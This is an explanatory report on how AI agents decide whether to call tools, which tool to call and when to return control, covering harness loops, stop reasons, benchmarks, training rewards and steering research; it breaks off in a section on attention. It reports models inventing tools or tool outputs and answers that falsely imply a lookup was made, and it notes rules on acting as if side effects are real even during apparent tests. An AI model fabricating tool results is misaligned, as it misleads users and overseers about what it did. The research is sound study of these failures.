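# How reliably AI agents choose tools and hand back control

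## What happens when a model calls a tool?

An AI agent is a language model that ordinary software runs in a loop so that it can act outside the conversation, such as by changing a calendar, searching the web, editing a program's files or clicking through a website. The model itself only produces text. When it writes text in an agreed format, a program called the harness treats that text as a request, carries it out and returns the result to the model as further input. Each request is a tool call, and the functions the model can request are its tools. The harness also supplies the rest of the model's input and controls whether the loop continues.

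Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes tool use in *How tool use works* as a contract between an application and a model. The application's developer defines the available operations and their inputs, and the model decides when and how to call them. ("Decides" here means that the text the model generates determines whether and how an operation is called.) The harness runs the calls, and the model never runs anything itself. An agent's failure can therefore come from the model or from the harness. If an agent was asked to move a meeting and the meeting has not moved, the model may have written a bad call or none at all, or the harness may have mishandled a good one. These failures look the same to the person waiting for the meeting.

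### One request, step by step

Suppose a user types: "Move my Thursday meeting with the design team to Friday at ten, and tell the participants." The harness sends this message to the model together with a list of tool definitions. Here is what one of them could look like in Anthropic's format:

```json
{
  "name": "move_event",
  "description": "Move a calendar event. Does not notify participants.",
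  "input_schema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "event_id": {"type": "string"},
      "new_start": {"type": "string", "description": "e.g. 2026-12-11T10:00"}
    },
    "required": ["event_id", "new_start"]
  }
}
```

A tool's name and description are plain language, which the model processes like any other text. They are nearly all the information Claude has about the tool, because it receives only the tool's definition and the results of calls, never the underlying code. Claude has more to draw on for a few common tools, such as a command line or a text editor, because Anthropic publishes their definitions and has trained Claude on thousands of successful runs that use them. Anthropic says this makes calls to these tools more reliable than calls to custom equivalents.

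Say the harness also offers `find_events`, which searches the calendar, and `send_email`. Moving an event requires an event ID, and the user has not given one. A sensible first response from the model is therefore a call to `find_events` for Thursday. The harness runs the search and finds one matching event, with the addresses of four participants. It then sends the model a new request that contains the original message, the model's own call and the result. The model sees the full history each time, as GitHub explains in *The agent loop*, its description of how the coding agent Copilot CLI works. Now the model has what it needs for the second call:

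```json
{
  "type": "tool_use",
  "id": "toolu_02",
  "name": "move_event",
  "input": {"event_id": "evt_481", "new_start": "2026-12-11T10:00"}
}
```

The harness extracts the tool name and arguments, runs its own code for moving an event, and returns a tool result, perhaps just "Moved to Friday 11 December, 10:00". The result includes the ID of the call it answers, because a model can write several calls at once. In its third response, the model calls `send_email` with the four addresses and a short message it has written. After receiving the result, the model tells the user that the meeting has moved and the participants have been notified. The loop ends because this response contains no tool call. In total, the user sent one message, the model ran four times and the harness ran three tools.

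Other providers follow the same steps but format the same information differently. Open Responses' *Specification*, an open-source attempt to give all providers one format, builds on OpenAI's interface, where the arguments of a call are sent as a string of text rather than a nested object.

OpenAI and GitHub define "turn" differently. In *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, OpenAI's account of its own coding agent, a turn is everything from the user's message to the model's closing sentence. GitHub counts each run of the model as a turn. The meeting request takes one turn by OpenAI's count and four by GitHub's, so a limit of twenty turns means very different things in the two systems. From here on, this report uses OpenAI's definition.

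### Four decisions at every step

Each time the harness runs the model, the response determines whether to call a tool, which tool to call, what arguments to give it, and whether to stop. In the meeting request, each of these choices could go wrong on its own. The model could write that the meeting has moved without having called a tool. It could call `send_email` first and tell four people about a change that has not happened. It could call `move_event` with the right event but the wrong Friday. Or it could stop after `move_event`, so that the calendar is correct but the four people still expect to meet on Thursday.

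Errors in a tool call's arguments are easy to overlook because the call can still be well formed. Anthropic's *Tool use with Claude* gives an example in which a weather tool requires a location, the user asks only "What's the weather?", and Claude fills in New York. Anthropic writes that its Opus models are much more likely to notice that a value is missing and ask for it, while its Sonnet models might ask or might infer a reasonable value. A harness that checks calls against the tool's definition would accept the New York call because it includes a location and the location is text. An invented event ID would at least produce an error, but an invented email address might belong to a real person.

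In most harnesses, a model stops by not calling a tool. GitHub describes its harness as "purely mechanical". If the model's response includes tool calls, the harness runs them and calls the model again; otherwise, the loop ends. The Agent Client Protocol, a standard for communication between code editors and coding agents, likewise ends a turn when no tool calls are pending. There is no separate check on whether the model has finished, so if it writes "Next I'll tell the participants" without attaching a call, it stops before taking that step.

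Developers can make some of these decisions for the model, usually with a setting called `tool_choice`. The setting doesn't ensure that the arguments are correct. On "auto", the default, the model can call a tool or answer directly. In Open Responses, "required" makes the model call at least one tool, "none" prevents it from calling any, and naming a particular function leaves it only the arguments to fill in. Open Responses also lets developers specify a list of allowed tools. The model still receives every tool's definition, but the server must reject or suppress any call to a tool outside the list. For example, a developer could leave `send_email` off a calendar assistant's list until the user has approved the new time.

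### Two ways in which control returns

After the model writes its call to `move_event`, it stops generating while the harness runs the tool and returns the result. The model also stops after its closing sentence, but then the harness waits for the user to write again. Only this second stop hands back control in the full sense. OpenAI describes the closing message as the point at which, from the agent's perspective, the work is complete and control returns to the user. That message can also be a question. If the search had found two Thursday meetings with the design team, asking which one the user meant would have been a good way to end the turn.

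Whether the brief return happens depends on where the tool runs. Anthropic distinguishes client tools, which run in the developer's application, from server tools such as web search and code execution, which run on Anthropic's machines. With server tools, a second loop runs inside the provider's system. The model can search, read the results and search again, and the harness may receive nothing until several searches are done.

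Third parties can also supply tools through a common standard, the Model Context Protocol (MCP). A company that runs a calendar service can put its tools on an MCP server once, and any harness that supports the protocol can then offer them to a model. Open Responses describes an MCP tool's code as sitting outside the model provider's system, but says control does not return to the developer before the tool is called. This applies when the provider connects to the MCP server. A developer can also build the connection into the harness, in which case an MCP call goes through the harness like any other call.

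A harness that receives each tool call before the call runs can check it, record it, or hold it until a person approves. When the provider runs the tool, the call has usually taken effect by the time the harness is notified.

### What the stop reason tells the harness

The harness has to distinguish between kinds of return. In Anthropic's interface, every successful response includes a `stop_reason` field for this purpose. Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback* lists the field's seven possible values as of December 2026. Lengths here are in tokens, the words or pieces of words that a model reads and writes.

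| Stop reason | What happened | What the harness should do |
|---|---|---|
| `end_turn` | The model completed its reply | Use the reply (in rare cases it is empty) |
| `tool_use` | The model called a tool that the harness must run | Run it, return the result, call the model again |
| `pause_turn` | The provider's own loop of server tools reached its limit | Send the response back unchanged so that the model can go on |
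| `max_tokens` | The reply reached the length limit set in the request | Raise the limit, or have the model continue |
| `stop_sequence` | The model wrote a string that the developer had named as a stopping point | Check which string it was |
| `refusal` | The model declined, or a safety classifier stepped in | Read the stated category; usually, retry on another model |
| `model_context_window_exceeded` | Input and output together filled all the space the model has | Treat the reply as cut off |

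The first two stop reasons normally result from the model's decisions. The others mostly mean that a limit, a setting or a filter took effect, and these are the ones a simple harness mishandles. The basic loop in Anthropic's documentation continues while the stop reason is `tool_use` and exits on any other value. One of the short code samples there labels the loop's output the "final response". If the model reached the length limit halfway through writing the call to `send_email`, the sample loop would exit with the meeting moved, the call incomplete and nobody notified. Elsewhere on the same page, Anthropic advises checking the stop reason every time. If a call is cut off, it recommends a new request with a higher limit, since only a complete call can run.

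A turn pauses when the provider's loop reaches its limit, by default ten iterations in one request, and the response then contains unfinished work. To continue, the harness should add that response to the history unchanged and resend everything with the same tools and no new user message. If the tools were running in a container (a sealed-off computing environment), the harness must also send the container's ID, or files from earlier in the turn are lost.

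The model can also call a server tool and a client tool in the same response, such as a web search and `move_event`. The response then arrives as `tool_use` while the search is still pending, and the only sign of this is that the search has no result attached. The harness should run the client tool and return its result with nothing after it. If the harness adds text after the result, the request fails, because the text would end the model's turn while the search was still pending.

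Refusals can also go unnoticed because they come back with a success code. Most software watches for the error codes that failed requests return, but a harness that checks only for those will treat a refusal or a truncated reply as normal. `end_turn` shows only that the model completed its reply. Whether the task is done is harder for a harness to determine.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (version of October 27, 2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, describes the decision to stop more explicitly. Every message from the model has a required true-or-false field, `end_turn`, which indicates whether the model would like to "stop taking actions and yield control back to the application". The field has been there since the first *Model Spec*, of May 2024. Most of the four decisions have their own place in the message. The recipient field names the tool, the content holds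 the arguments, and `end_turn` records the choice to stop, which is no longer just a by-product of not calling anything. OpenAI cautions that some of these definitions may describe features still under development, so they are better evidence of the design than of what developers see in the public interface. The version of October 29, 2026, announced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, has since reorganized the guidance around five values.

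### Calls that a retry cannot undo

If a chatbot writes a poor answer, the user loses a minute and can ask for another. A mistaken tool call can be harder to undo because some calls change things. Searching a calendar twice does no harm. A meeting moved to the wrong day can be moved back, but a participant may already have booked a train. A sent email can't be taken back. Trying again can also add to the damage. If the email goes out but its confirmation gets lost on the way back, a harness that repeats the call sends the email twice.

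In the 2025 Model Spec, OpenAI tells the model to take extra care with actions whose side effects are difficult or impossible to reverse, such as sending an email or deleting a file. The 2026 version adds a rule, quoted by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), that the model should treat the side effects of its actions as real unless it has explicit instructions otherwise, even when the task looks like a simulation or a test. The same revision relaxed the principle that the model should control and communicate its side effects. Previously, neither developers nor users could override this principle. It is now a user-level principle, so an explicit instruction from the user can override it.

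## How does a model decide whether to call a tool at all?

A model chooses between calling a tool and answering in the same way that it produces any other text, by computing a probability for every token that could come next. The harness sends the tool definitions as structured data, but they reach the model as text. Anthropic's *implement tool use* shows a template for this text, which opens with "In this environment you have access to a set of tools", followed by formatting instructions, the definitions and the developer's own system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation). The user's message comes next, and then the model starts to write either a call or an answer.

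### One token against another

Some open models, such as Alibaba's Qwen family, have a special token that opens a call, which makes the choice measurable. Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, compare the probability of that token with the probability of its strongest rival:

P(call) = p(tool token) / (p(tool token) + p(best other token))

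Suppose the tool token has a probability of 0.30 and the most likely ordinary word has 0.20. P(call) is then 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.20) = 0.6. Software that always takes the most likely token will call a tool whenever P(call) is above 0.5. Software that samples from the probabilities can call a tool on one run and answer directly on the next, given the same request. A model that reasons in writing before it acts makes this choice later, when the probabilities also depend on the reasoning it has written.

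A developer can force or forbid calls at this point with the `tool_choice` setting. Anthropic's *Choosing a model* explains that the provider forces a call by writing the beginning of the model's reply, so the model writes no explanation or reasoning before the call. According to a newer page, Anthropic's *define tools*, forcing a call produces an error if the developer has switched on manual extended thinking, a mode in which the model reasons at length before it replies. A forced call also may not be sensible, since the model must call a tool even if the user writes only "thanks".

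When tool choice is set to "auto", the model decides whether to call a tool, and developers influence that decision mostly through the system prompt. Anthropic's *Claude Cookbook* warns that Claude can be "over-eager to call tools" on this setting. Its sample prompt tells Claude to search the web only for questions it can't answer confidently from existing knowledge.

### When a call is worth making

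Over-calling and tool skipping are errors only relative to some standard of need. A model can't know what is in a user's calendar, so it needs `find_events` to move the Thursday meeting. For a sum or a historical date, the need depends on the model. Zeng, You and colleagues (2026), in *The Tool-Overuse Illusion*, write the standard as an inequality. A call is worth making if

P(correct with tool) − P(correct without) > (λ / R) × (cost with tool − cost without)

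where R is the value of a correct answer and λ is the weight given to costs such as time, tokens or fees. If a calculator raises the chance of a correct answer from 97% to 98%, the call is worthwhile only if it costs less than a hundredth of what a correct answer is worth. If λ is zero, any gain at all justifies a call.

Cheng and colleagues use a simpler test that ignores cost. They gave each question to a model ten times without tools, and counted a tool as necessary if the model failed even once. Then they offered a calculator for 4,000 arithmetic problems and a search tool for the 817 questions of TruthfulQA, a set of factual questions, and recorded whether the model called it. These are the two kinds of mismatch, as percentages of all questions:

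| Model | Arithmetic: needless call | Arithmetic: skipped call | TruthfulQA: needless call | TruthfulQA: skipped call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 38.2 | 3.5 | 13.2 | 17.9 |
| Qwen3-4B | 12.0 | 14.5 | 23.1 | 18.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.4 | 30.1 | 14.9 | 15.9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 15.0 | 39.0 | 12.7 | 20.1 |

Every model here sometimes calls a tool it doesn't need and sometimes skips one it does. Qwen3-8B calls tools too often on arithmetic and leans towards skipping needed calls on factual questions, while the smaller Qwen model leans towards unneeded calls on factual questions. By the strict definition used here, a model needs a tool even for a question it gets right nine times out of ten without one, so some of the skipped calls will not have led to a wrong answer.

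A needless tool call can make a model less accurate. Zeng and colleagues tested models on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, with and without a Python interpreter. On the problems that Gemini 3 Pro Preview got right at least half the time without the tool, its accuracy fell from 98.0% to 86.5% once it had the tool, and it made an average of 0.86 calls per problem. Zeng and colleagues attribute such losses to the extra text that a call adds to the model's input. That can't fully explain them, because GPT-5.2 lost 4.3 points while making only one call per ten problems, so nearly half of those calls would have had to turn a right answer into a wrong one. Part of the drop is probably an artifact of picking the easy problems by the models' scores without tools, since a group picked for high scores tends to score lower when measured again.

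### How training forms the habit

Toolformer (2023) was an early demonstration that a language model could learn when and how to call tools from examples it had largely generated itself. Developers now commonly start with supervised training, in which the model learns to imitate recorded runs that contain well-formed calls, and then use reinforcement learning. In that stage, the model attempts each task many times, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely.

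It matters a great deal whether the score covers the tool call itself or only the final answer. *Advancing SLM Tool-Use Capability using Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a study of small language models, describes a reward for the call itself. The model gets a few points for valid formatting, more for naming the right tool, and the most, with a weight of 0.5, for the right arguments. If it makes more calls than expected, it gets fewer points for names and arguments. This reward requires knowing the right calls in advance, which is often impractical for long tasks, so their score usually depends only on whether the final answer is correct.

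An outcome-only reward sets λ to zero. In GRPO, a widely used training method, the model makes a group of attempts at the same problem, and each attempt is judged against the group's average. An attempt that solves the problem with no calls gets the same score as one that solves it with six, so training doesn't favor the attempt with fewer calls. Zeng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B this way and found that its calls rose from 2.2 to 6.8 per problem on competition mathematics. They then continued training with a penalty of 0.05 points per call on correct answers. In the final tests, the penalized model averaged 1.7 calls per problem, compared with 5.1 for the model trained on outcomes alone, and its accuracy was 1.1 points lower.

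Some of the growth in calls was surely useful, since the same outcome-only training raised the model's GSM8K score from 61% to 92%. *Learning to Use Tools* (2026) reports a case where more calling seems to be purely an improvement. On Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle, reinforcement learning raised a model's working calls from less than one per attempt to about one, and its accuracy also rose.

Outcome-only rewards can also discourage models from exploring tools, according to *ToolVision* (2026), which trains models to use visual tools such as text recognition. It also warns that a flat bonus for every call encourages valid but useless calls. Outcome-only rewards can push models towards or away from tools because reinforcement learning strengthens whatever already succeeds. A model that starts with clumsy calls and decent direct answers will drift towards answering directly, while one whose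 calls already help will drift towards calling. *ToolVision* therefore measures, before reinforcement learning, which questions the model answers better with a tool, and gives extra reward for successful tool use only on those questions.

Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When Not to Act*, start from a related problem. Once a model calls tools on nearly every attempt, training contains almost no evidence of what it could do without them. Their method, EAPO, blocks tools in at least 2 of every 16 attempts. It also scales the penalty for calls by the difficulty of the question. With d as the share of attempts that fail, the reward for an attempt becomes

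adjusted reward = (d + (1 − d) × ε) × original reward

where ε is 1 for an attempt that makes no more calls than the leanest correct attempt, and shrinks with every call beyond that. If all 16 attempts succeed, d is 0 and a wasteful attempt can lose nearly its whole reward. If only 2 succeed, d is 0.875, and extra calls can cost at most an eighth of it. The model is thus free to experiment on hard questions.

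With the method, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 2.08 searches per factual question, compared with 2.87 under ordinary GRPO, and its answers improved. The method did much less for mathematics. The trained model still made 1.01 tool calls per GSM8K problem, although the original model solved 90% of these problems without a tool.

### Irrelevant cues and invented tools

Training can also teach a model to call tools in response to irrelevant features of a request, because the final answer can be right despite a pointless call. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 500 factual questions, which benefit from web search, and 500 mathematics problems, which benefit from Python. They added a meaningless tag that looked like a web index reference to the factual questions only. After training, they added the same tag to mathematics problems from GSM8K. The model searched the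 web for 40.1% of the tagged problems and 0.9% of the same problems without the tag.

Tags that resembled Python code, attached to the mathematics problems in training, had no comparable effect. Yang and colleagues connect this to how well the model had learned each task, because its accuracy on factual questions rose during training while its accuracy on mathematics stayed flat. They propose that a shortcut forms only for a tool the model has learned to use well, which would mean that more capable agents are more prone to such shortcuts. The evidence is a comparison of two cases, one tool the model learned to use well and one it did not. As a remedy, a second model, GPT-5 Nano, judged whether each call was necessary, and the model being trained lost half a point for each unnecessary call. This worked in every setting they report, and searches on the tagged problems fell to almost nothing.

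In other cases the model calls a tool that doesn't exist. In *The Reasoning Trap*, Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025) wrote requests that each required one of 296 tools, then withheld that tool. The model had either no tools or a single irrelevant one, such as a calculator for a question about the weather. The right response is to say that the necessary tool is missing. With no tools, Qwen2.5-7B invented a tool or its output in 34.8% of cases. After reinforcement learning on tool use with written reasoning, it did so in 90.2% of cases with no tools and 100% with an irrelevant one. Training only on mathematics, without tools, also raised both rates.

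Yin and colleagues attribute the increase to reasoning rather than to reinforcement learning itself, because the same training without a reasoning step raised the first rate only to 41.4%. But the version with reasoning also improved more on the training task, where its score rose from 0.22 to 0.45 while the other version reached 0.28. The comparison therefore can't fully separate the effect of reasoning from that of how much training had changed the model. Newer models did much better on the no-tools test. Qwen3-32B invented tools in 5.1% of cases with its thinking mode off and 8.8% with it on. When it had an irrelevant tool, it still failed about half the time in either mode.

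### ToolFailBench

Most of these experiments use small models and one or two tools. *ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026) tested a wider range of models and separated skipped calls from needless ones. Its 1,000 tasks are divided equally among finance, medicine, law, cybersecurity and real estate, with nine tools for each field. Each task is a single exchange in which the model receives a question, may call a tool, and writes an answer.

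The model needs a tool in 750 of the tasks. Soni made up the tool results so that they contradict what a model is likely to remember, such as a company's share price. An answer containing the remembered value shows that the model didn't use the result. The other 250 tasks come with the same tools but need none of them. Each field has a shared system prompt with instructions on when to call a tool and when to answer directly.

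Each response to a task that needs a tool gets one of four labels. It is labeled correct if the model calls the expected tool and uses the result, skipped if the model makes no valid call that the harness could run, ignored if the model makes the call but doesn't use the result, and fabricated if the model adds invented details to the result. On tasks that need no tool, the possible errors are an unnecessary call and a wrong direct answer. A rule-based program and two language models each label every response, and the majority label is used. All three gave different labels in only 1.5% of cases.

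Of the 22 models that Soni ran, 19 produced valid records of the full test. Here is a selection, with percentages of the tasks that needed a tool in the first four columns and of the tasks that needed none in the last:

| Model | Clean tool use | Skipped | Ignored result | Fabricated | Unnecessary call |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4.3 | 86.33 | 11.80 | 1.74 | 0.13 | 0.81 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 82.68 | 12.08 | 4.43 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
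| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 79.28 | 15.64 | 4.41 | 0.67 | 0.00 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 79.14 | 14.17 | 5.48 | 1.20 | 0.00 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 79.00 | 18.57 | 2.02 | 0.40 | 0.00 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 75.84 | 17.45 | 4.30 | 2.42 | 1.20 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 62.58 | 24.23 | 11.17 | 2.02 | 77.73 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 47.32 | 20.64 | 30.43 | 1.61 | 98.39 |

Grok-4.3 ranked first, though its lead over the next two models is within or close to the margin of error. On tasks that needed a tool, the most common error for 18 of the 19 models was skipping the call. Llama-3.1-8B more often made the call and then ignored the result. Seventeen models almost never called a tool needlessly, while the two Llama models did so most of the time. Size doesn't explain the difference, because Llama-3.1-70B is about as large as Qwen2.5-72B, which almost never made needless calls.

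Llama-3.1-70B called tools on more than three quarters of the tasks that needed none, but skipped a quarter of the calls it should have made. These results are compatible because this benchmark defines a skip as the absence of a valid call, which includes failed attempts. GLM-4-9B and Mistral-7B, which Soni left out of the ranking, made no valid calls on the tasks that needed them, but some of their answers cited a tool by name and gave plausible figures. A reader who saw only the answer would think the model had looked the figures up.

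The near-absence of over-calling conflicts with the results of *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026). Their benchmark, When2Tool, has 15 single-step environments with easy, medium and hard tasks, ranging from "20 + 20" to arithmetic with numbers in the trillions. With no guidance on when to use tools, Llama-3.3-70B made 1,482 calls on 750 easy tasks, and Qwen3-1.7B made 864. Soni's models had instructions on when to answer directly, which may explain part of the gap. But brief instructions alone have little effect. When Sun and colleagues told models to use tools "only if necessary", the average fell by just 0.06 calls per task. The tasks probably matter more, because When2Tool provides a perfectly suited calculator for even the easiest sum.

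Each ToolFailBench task is a single exchange, so the benchmark can't show how models recover from a mistake or chain several calls. Its tool results are invented, and they contradict what a model has learned more consistently than the data a deployed agent will usually see. This mainly affects the measured rate of ignored results, since a model that skips the call never sees the contradiction. Many of the tested models are also old. Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 date from 2024, and Anthropic's documentation has moved on from Claude Haiku 4.5, one of the two Claude models tested, to Haiku 5.5. The scores are therefore a poor guide to the best models of December 2026.

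### Signs of the decision before the first token

A model skips a needed call because it has no usable information about its own limits or because that information doesn't affect what it writes. Researchers try to tell these two causes apart by examining hidden states, the lists of numbers that represent the model's input at each layer and position. They train a linear probe, which multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results to predict whether the model needs a tool.

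Sun and colleagues trained such probes on 900 tasks, labelling each one by whether the model failed it without tools. The probes used the hidden state at the last token of the input, before the model had written anything. On 2,250 new tasks, their AUROC was between 0.89 and 0.96 for six models. AUROC is the chance that a probe scores a random task that needs a tool above a random task that doesn't, so guessing would give 0.5.

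Cheng and colleagues trained one probe to predict whether a tool was necessary and another to predict whether the model would call it. Both worked well on arithmetic. They then took the cases where the model's choice didn't match the need and sorted them by where the error arose. In most, the first probe correctly predicted whether a tool was necessary, often by a wide margin, but the model did the opposite. Cheng and colleagues call this a "knowing-doing gap". As further evidence, they note that the directions along which the two probes separate their cases are almost perpendicular in the last layers, at the position that determines the next token.

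"Knowing" is a strong word for this. A successful probe shows that the information can be extracted from the hidden state, but the model may not use it. The probe may also rely on simpler cues in the question rather than on the model's limits. For example, long sums look harder than short ones, and the hard factual tasks in When2Tool are about invented places and events. Cheng and colleagues' necessity probe was noticeably weaker on TruthfulQA, where the wording of a question offers few such cues. Perpendicular directions are weak evidence too, because two unrelated directions in a space of thousands of dimensions are nearly always close to perpendicular. The probes do improve behavior when developers act on their output, which is stronger evidence.

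### Correcting one error without causing the other

Discouraging tool calls to prevent over-calling also makes models skip calls they need. When Sun and colleagues told models that tools were expensive and to use them sparingly, the models made 0.46 fewer calls per task and lost 8.4 points of accuracy on average. The loss was largest on hard tasks, 11.1 points, where the tools were most useful. Asking the model to reason first about whether it needed a tool helped somewhat on easy tasks but badly hurt some models' performance. Llama-3.1-8B fell from 79.5% to 31.2% because it described the call it was going to make and then never wrote a valid one.

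Training can have the same side effect. Yin and colleagues tried to stop their model from inventing tools by using direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse responses. The rate of invented tools fell from 90.2% to 55.8% when no tool was available, but the model's score on ordinary tool tasks dropped from 0.45 to 0.34. Zeng and colleagues had better results with DPO. They paired a model's own attempts at the same problem, preferring those with few calls to those with many. After this training, ReTool-32B, a model trained for tool use, made 82.8% fewer calls and its accuracy rose by three points. The pairs covered only problems where the model could manage with fewer calls, which may be why the training did no damage elsewhere.

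Ke, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Neurons Reveal When LLMs Misuse Tools*, show that changing a model's internal activity to prevent unwarranted tool calls can also prevent needed ones. They computed the average difference in neuron activity between runs where the model called tools correctly and runs where it didn't. Adding this difference to the model's activity as it runs, a technique known as activation steering, makes calls more or less likely, depending on the direction. (Similar methods can shift which tool a model picks.) Without steering, Qwen3-4B called a nonexistent tool on 53.4% of requests that came with no tools. Strong steering lowered this rate to zero in one direction and raised it to 88.6% in the other. But steering affects every request. In Qwen3-14B, it cut calls to nonexistent tools from 42.0% to 2.3%, but also cut correct calls on tasks that needed a tool from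 76.7% to 58.1%.

Their system, PRISMS, therefore steers only when it detects a likely error. Before the model starts its reply, one detector estimates the risk of over-calling and another the risk of a missed call. The system steers away from a call if the first risk is above a threshold, and towards one if only the second is. Across six models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, the rate of calls made when no suitable tool was available fell from 13.1% to 2.6% on average, and the rate of correct calls on tasks that needed one rose from 68.9% to 83.1%. When Ke and colleagues shuffled the detectors' decisions for Qwen3-4B, so that the system steered equally often but on the wrong requests, most of the benefit disappeared.

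One or two neurons were enough to detect a missed call, and 2 to 16 were enough to detect over-calling. Randomly chosen sets of the same size detected the errors almost equally well, so the signal is spread widely through the model rather than confined to a few dedicated neurons. The choice of neurons mattered only for steering, where random sets had much less effect. The detection scores were mostly above 0.9, partly because Ke and colleagues left out borderline requests, which made the test easier. They kept only requests on which a model erred in all eight attempts or in none.

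Two simpler methods also act on individual requests. Sun and colleagues' Probe&Prefill starts the model's reply with a sentence such as "I need to use a tool for this question", depending on the probe's prediction. It saved 0.48 calls per task, about as many as the instruction to use tools sparingly, but lowered accuracy by 1.7 points, compared with 8.4 for the instruction. The Llama models sometimes did not follow the sentence, so the method had to start the call itself. Cheng and colleagues used their probe to force or block the token that opens a call. For Qwen3-8B, this reduced mismatches from 41.6% to 9.4% on arithmetic and from 30.5% to 19.9% on TruthfulQA, where the probe was weaker.

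All three methods require access to the model's hidden states or neurons, so developers can't apply them to closed models that they reach only through an API. Reasoning also complicates their use. When Qwen3-4B thinks before it replies, its activity at the end of the user's request barely predicts over-calling, so Ke and colleagues had to move the detector to the end of the reasoning. They also found that thinking made over-calling rarer and missed calls more common, whereas Yin and colleagues found more invented tools with thinking on, in models of the same family. But Ke and colleagues counted calls that the model actually made, while Yin and colleagues asked a language model to flag any response that made up a tool or its output. If a model thinks, makes no call and then reports an invented result, only Yin and colleagues' measure would count that as an invented tool use.

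## Why does a model pick the wrong tool when the right one is in the list?

A model that correctly decides to call a tool can still call the wrong one. If the calendar assistant also had a `send_sms` tool, it might text the four participants when the user wanted an email. *Don't Adapt Small Language Models for Tools* (2025) attributes this error to confusion between related tools. It distinguishes this from writing a plausible tool name that isn't in the list and from choosing an unrelated tool after misreading the request.

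Only a minority of faulty calls name the wrong tool. *Looking Is Not Picking* (Chen, 2026) tested three open models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on 300 tasks from the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), a public test of tool calling. The models named the right tool in 92.9% of runs, but got both the name and the arguments right in only 63.0%.

A model that names the wrong tool may have failed to connect the request with the right definition. Rewriting or reordering the list might fix that. Or the model may have made the connection but still given another tool's name a higher probability, in which case editing the list would do little. Chen's study and another from 2026 looked inside models for evidence of which failure occurs.

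### Tool vectors

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Calling Is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*, represent each tool by an average hidden state. They take two or three requests that should lead to the tool, run the model on each, and record its hidden state at the last token of the input. In most of their experiments the input ends with the opening of a tool call, so the next thing the model writes is a tool's name. The average of the recorded states is the tool vector:

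v(tool) = (h₁ + … + hₙ) / n

To find out which tool a new request needs, they compare its hidden state h with every tool vector by cosine similarity:

cos(h, v) = (h · v) / (|h| × |v|)

The result is 1 if the two vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. The predicted tool is the one with the highest similarity.

Real hidden states contain thousands of numbers, but this example uses two. Suppose the vector for a weather tool is (1, 0), the vector for a news tool is (0.8, 0.6), and a new request has the hidden state (0.95, 0.31). The hidden state's similarity is about 0.951 to weather and 0.947 to news. The model picks weather, but the gap is only 0.004, and Wu and colleagues use a small gap like this as a sign that the call may be wrong.

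The same vectors can change the choice. To steer from tool a to tool b, Wu and colleagues add a scaled difference of the two vectors to the hidden state:

h ← h + α × (v(b) − v(a))

The difference from weather to news is (−0.2, 0.6). In most experiments α is 0.7, which scales the difference to (−0.14, 0.42). Adding this moves the request to (0.81, 0.73), where its similarity is 0.743 to weather and 0.996 to news, so the choice changes to news. The addition happens once, before the model writes anything, and doesn't change the model's weights.

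### What steering can switch

For the main test, Wu and colleagues made up 15 tools, which gives 210 ordered pairs. For each pair, they took a request that wasn't used to build the vectors and that called for the first tool, then steered the model towards the second. Each of the eight models, which had 4 to 27 billion parameters, wrote the target tool's full name in 56 to 78% of pairs, compared with at most 1% without steering. Random changes of the same size switched the tool in at most 3 of the 210 pairs.

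Much of the shortfall comes from the tools' names. Wu and colleagues steered at the model's last layer, where the change affects only the first token of the reply. Four of their tools have names that begin with `get`, so steering from `get_weather` to `get_news` favors a token the model would have written anyway, and the model then completes the original name. The weather and news example above would fail with these names. This limit rules out 45 of the 210 pairs, and the three strongest models switched tools in 161 to 163 of the other 165.

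Steering was less reliable with real services. On a list of 15 web services from ToolBench, three in each of five subject areas, the eight models wrote the target's full name in only 23 to 37% of pairs. Steering usually moved the call to the right subject area, but the model often completed the name of the wrong service in that area. Steering failed in all the pairs Wu and colleagues sampled where both services were in the same area.

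They also report that steering cannot separate near-synonyms. It failed to turn `send_email` into `send_message` in all four trials on each of three models. They attribute this to the tools' nearly parallel vectors, which leave little difference to steer with. The shared first word, `send`, probably matters too, because `get_weather` and `fetch_weather` have even more similar vectors, yet steering from one to the other worked in two of four trials on every model. Switching between similar tools is harder but not always impossible. On MetaTool, a benchmark with ten similar candidates for each request, steering switched 64 to 68% of calls, and 47 to 57% among the most similar third of the pairs.

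A call to the wrong tool can look normal. When Wu and colleagues steered Gemma 3 4B from an alarm tool to a directions tool, the request "Set alarm for 7am" produced a call for a route from "current location" to "nearest hospital". Writing the new tool's name into the reply without steering changed the arguments in much the same way. The model seems to fill in whatever arguments the tool name requires, so a wrong name can lead it to invent arguments that pass the harness's format check.

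Steering might only raise the score of a particular tool's name, which would reveal little about how the model chooses. To test this, Wu and colleagues built a second direction from the weights that turn the hidden state into token scores. At the last layer, this direction switched at least as many calls as the tool vectors did, but earlier in the network the tool vectors switched more. About two thirds of the way through Qwen 3 4B, the tool vectors switched 46% of sampled pairs and the score-raising direction switched none. Wu and colleagues then removed the part of each steering direction that lines up with the scores of the tools' names. The remainder still produced 92 to 100% of the original switches in the middle layers where the two methods differed most, but almost none at the last layer. The model therefore makes at least part of the choice before it scores its next token.

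### Attention to the right tool

Chen's study measures attention, which determines how much each earlier token contributes to the hidden state at the current token. The sum of the attention weights on a tool's definition shows how heavily the model draws on that definition just before naming a tool.

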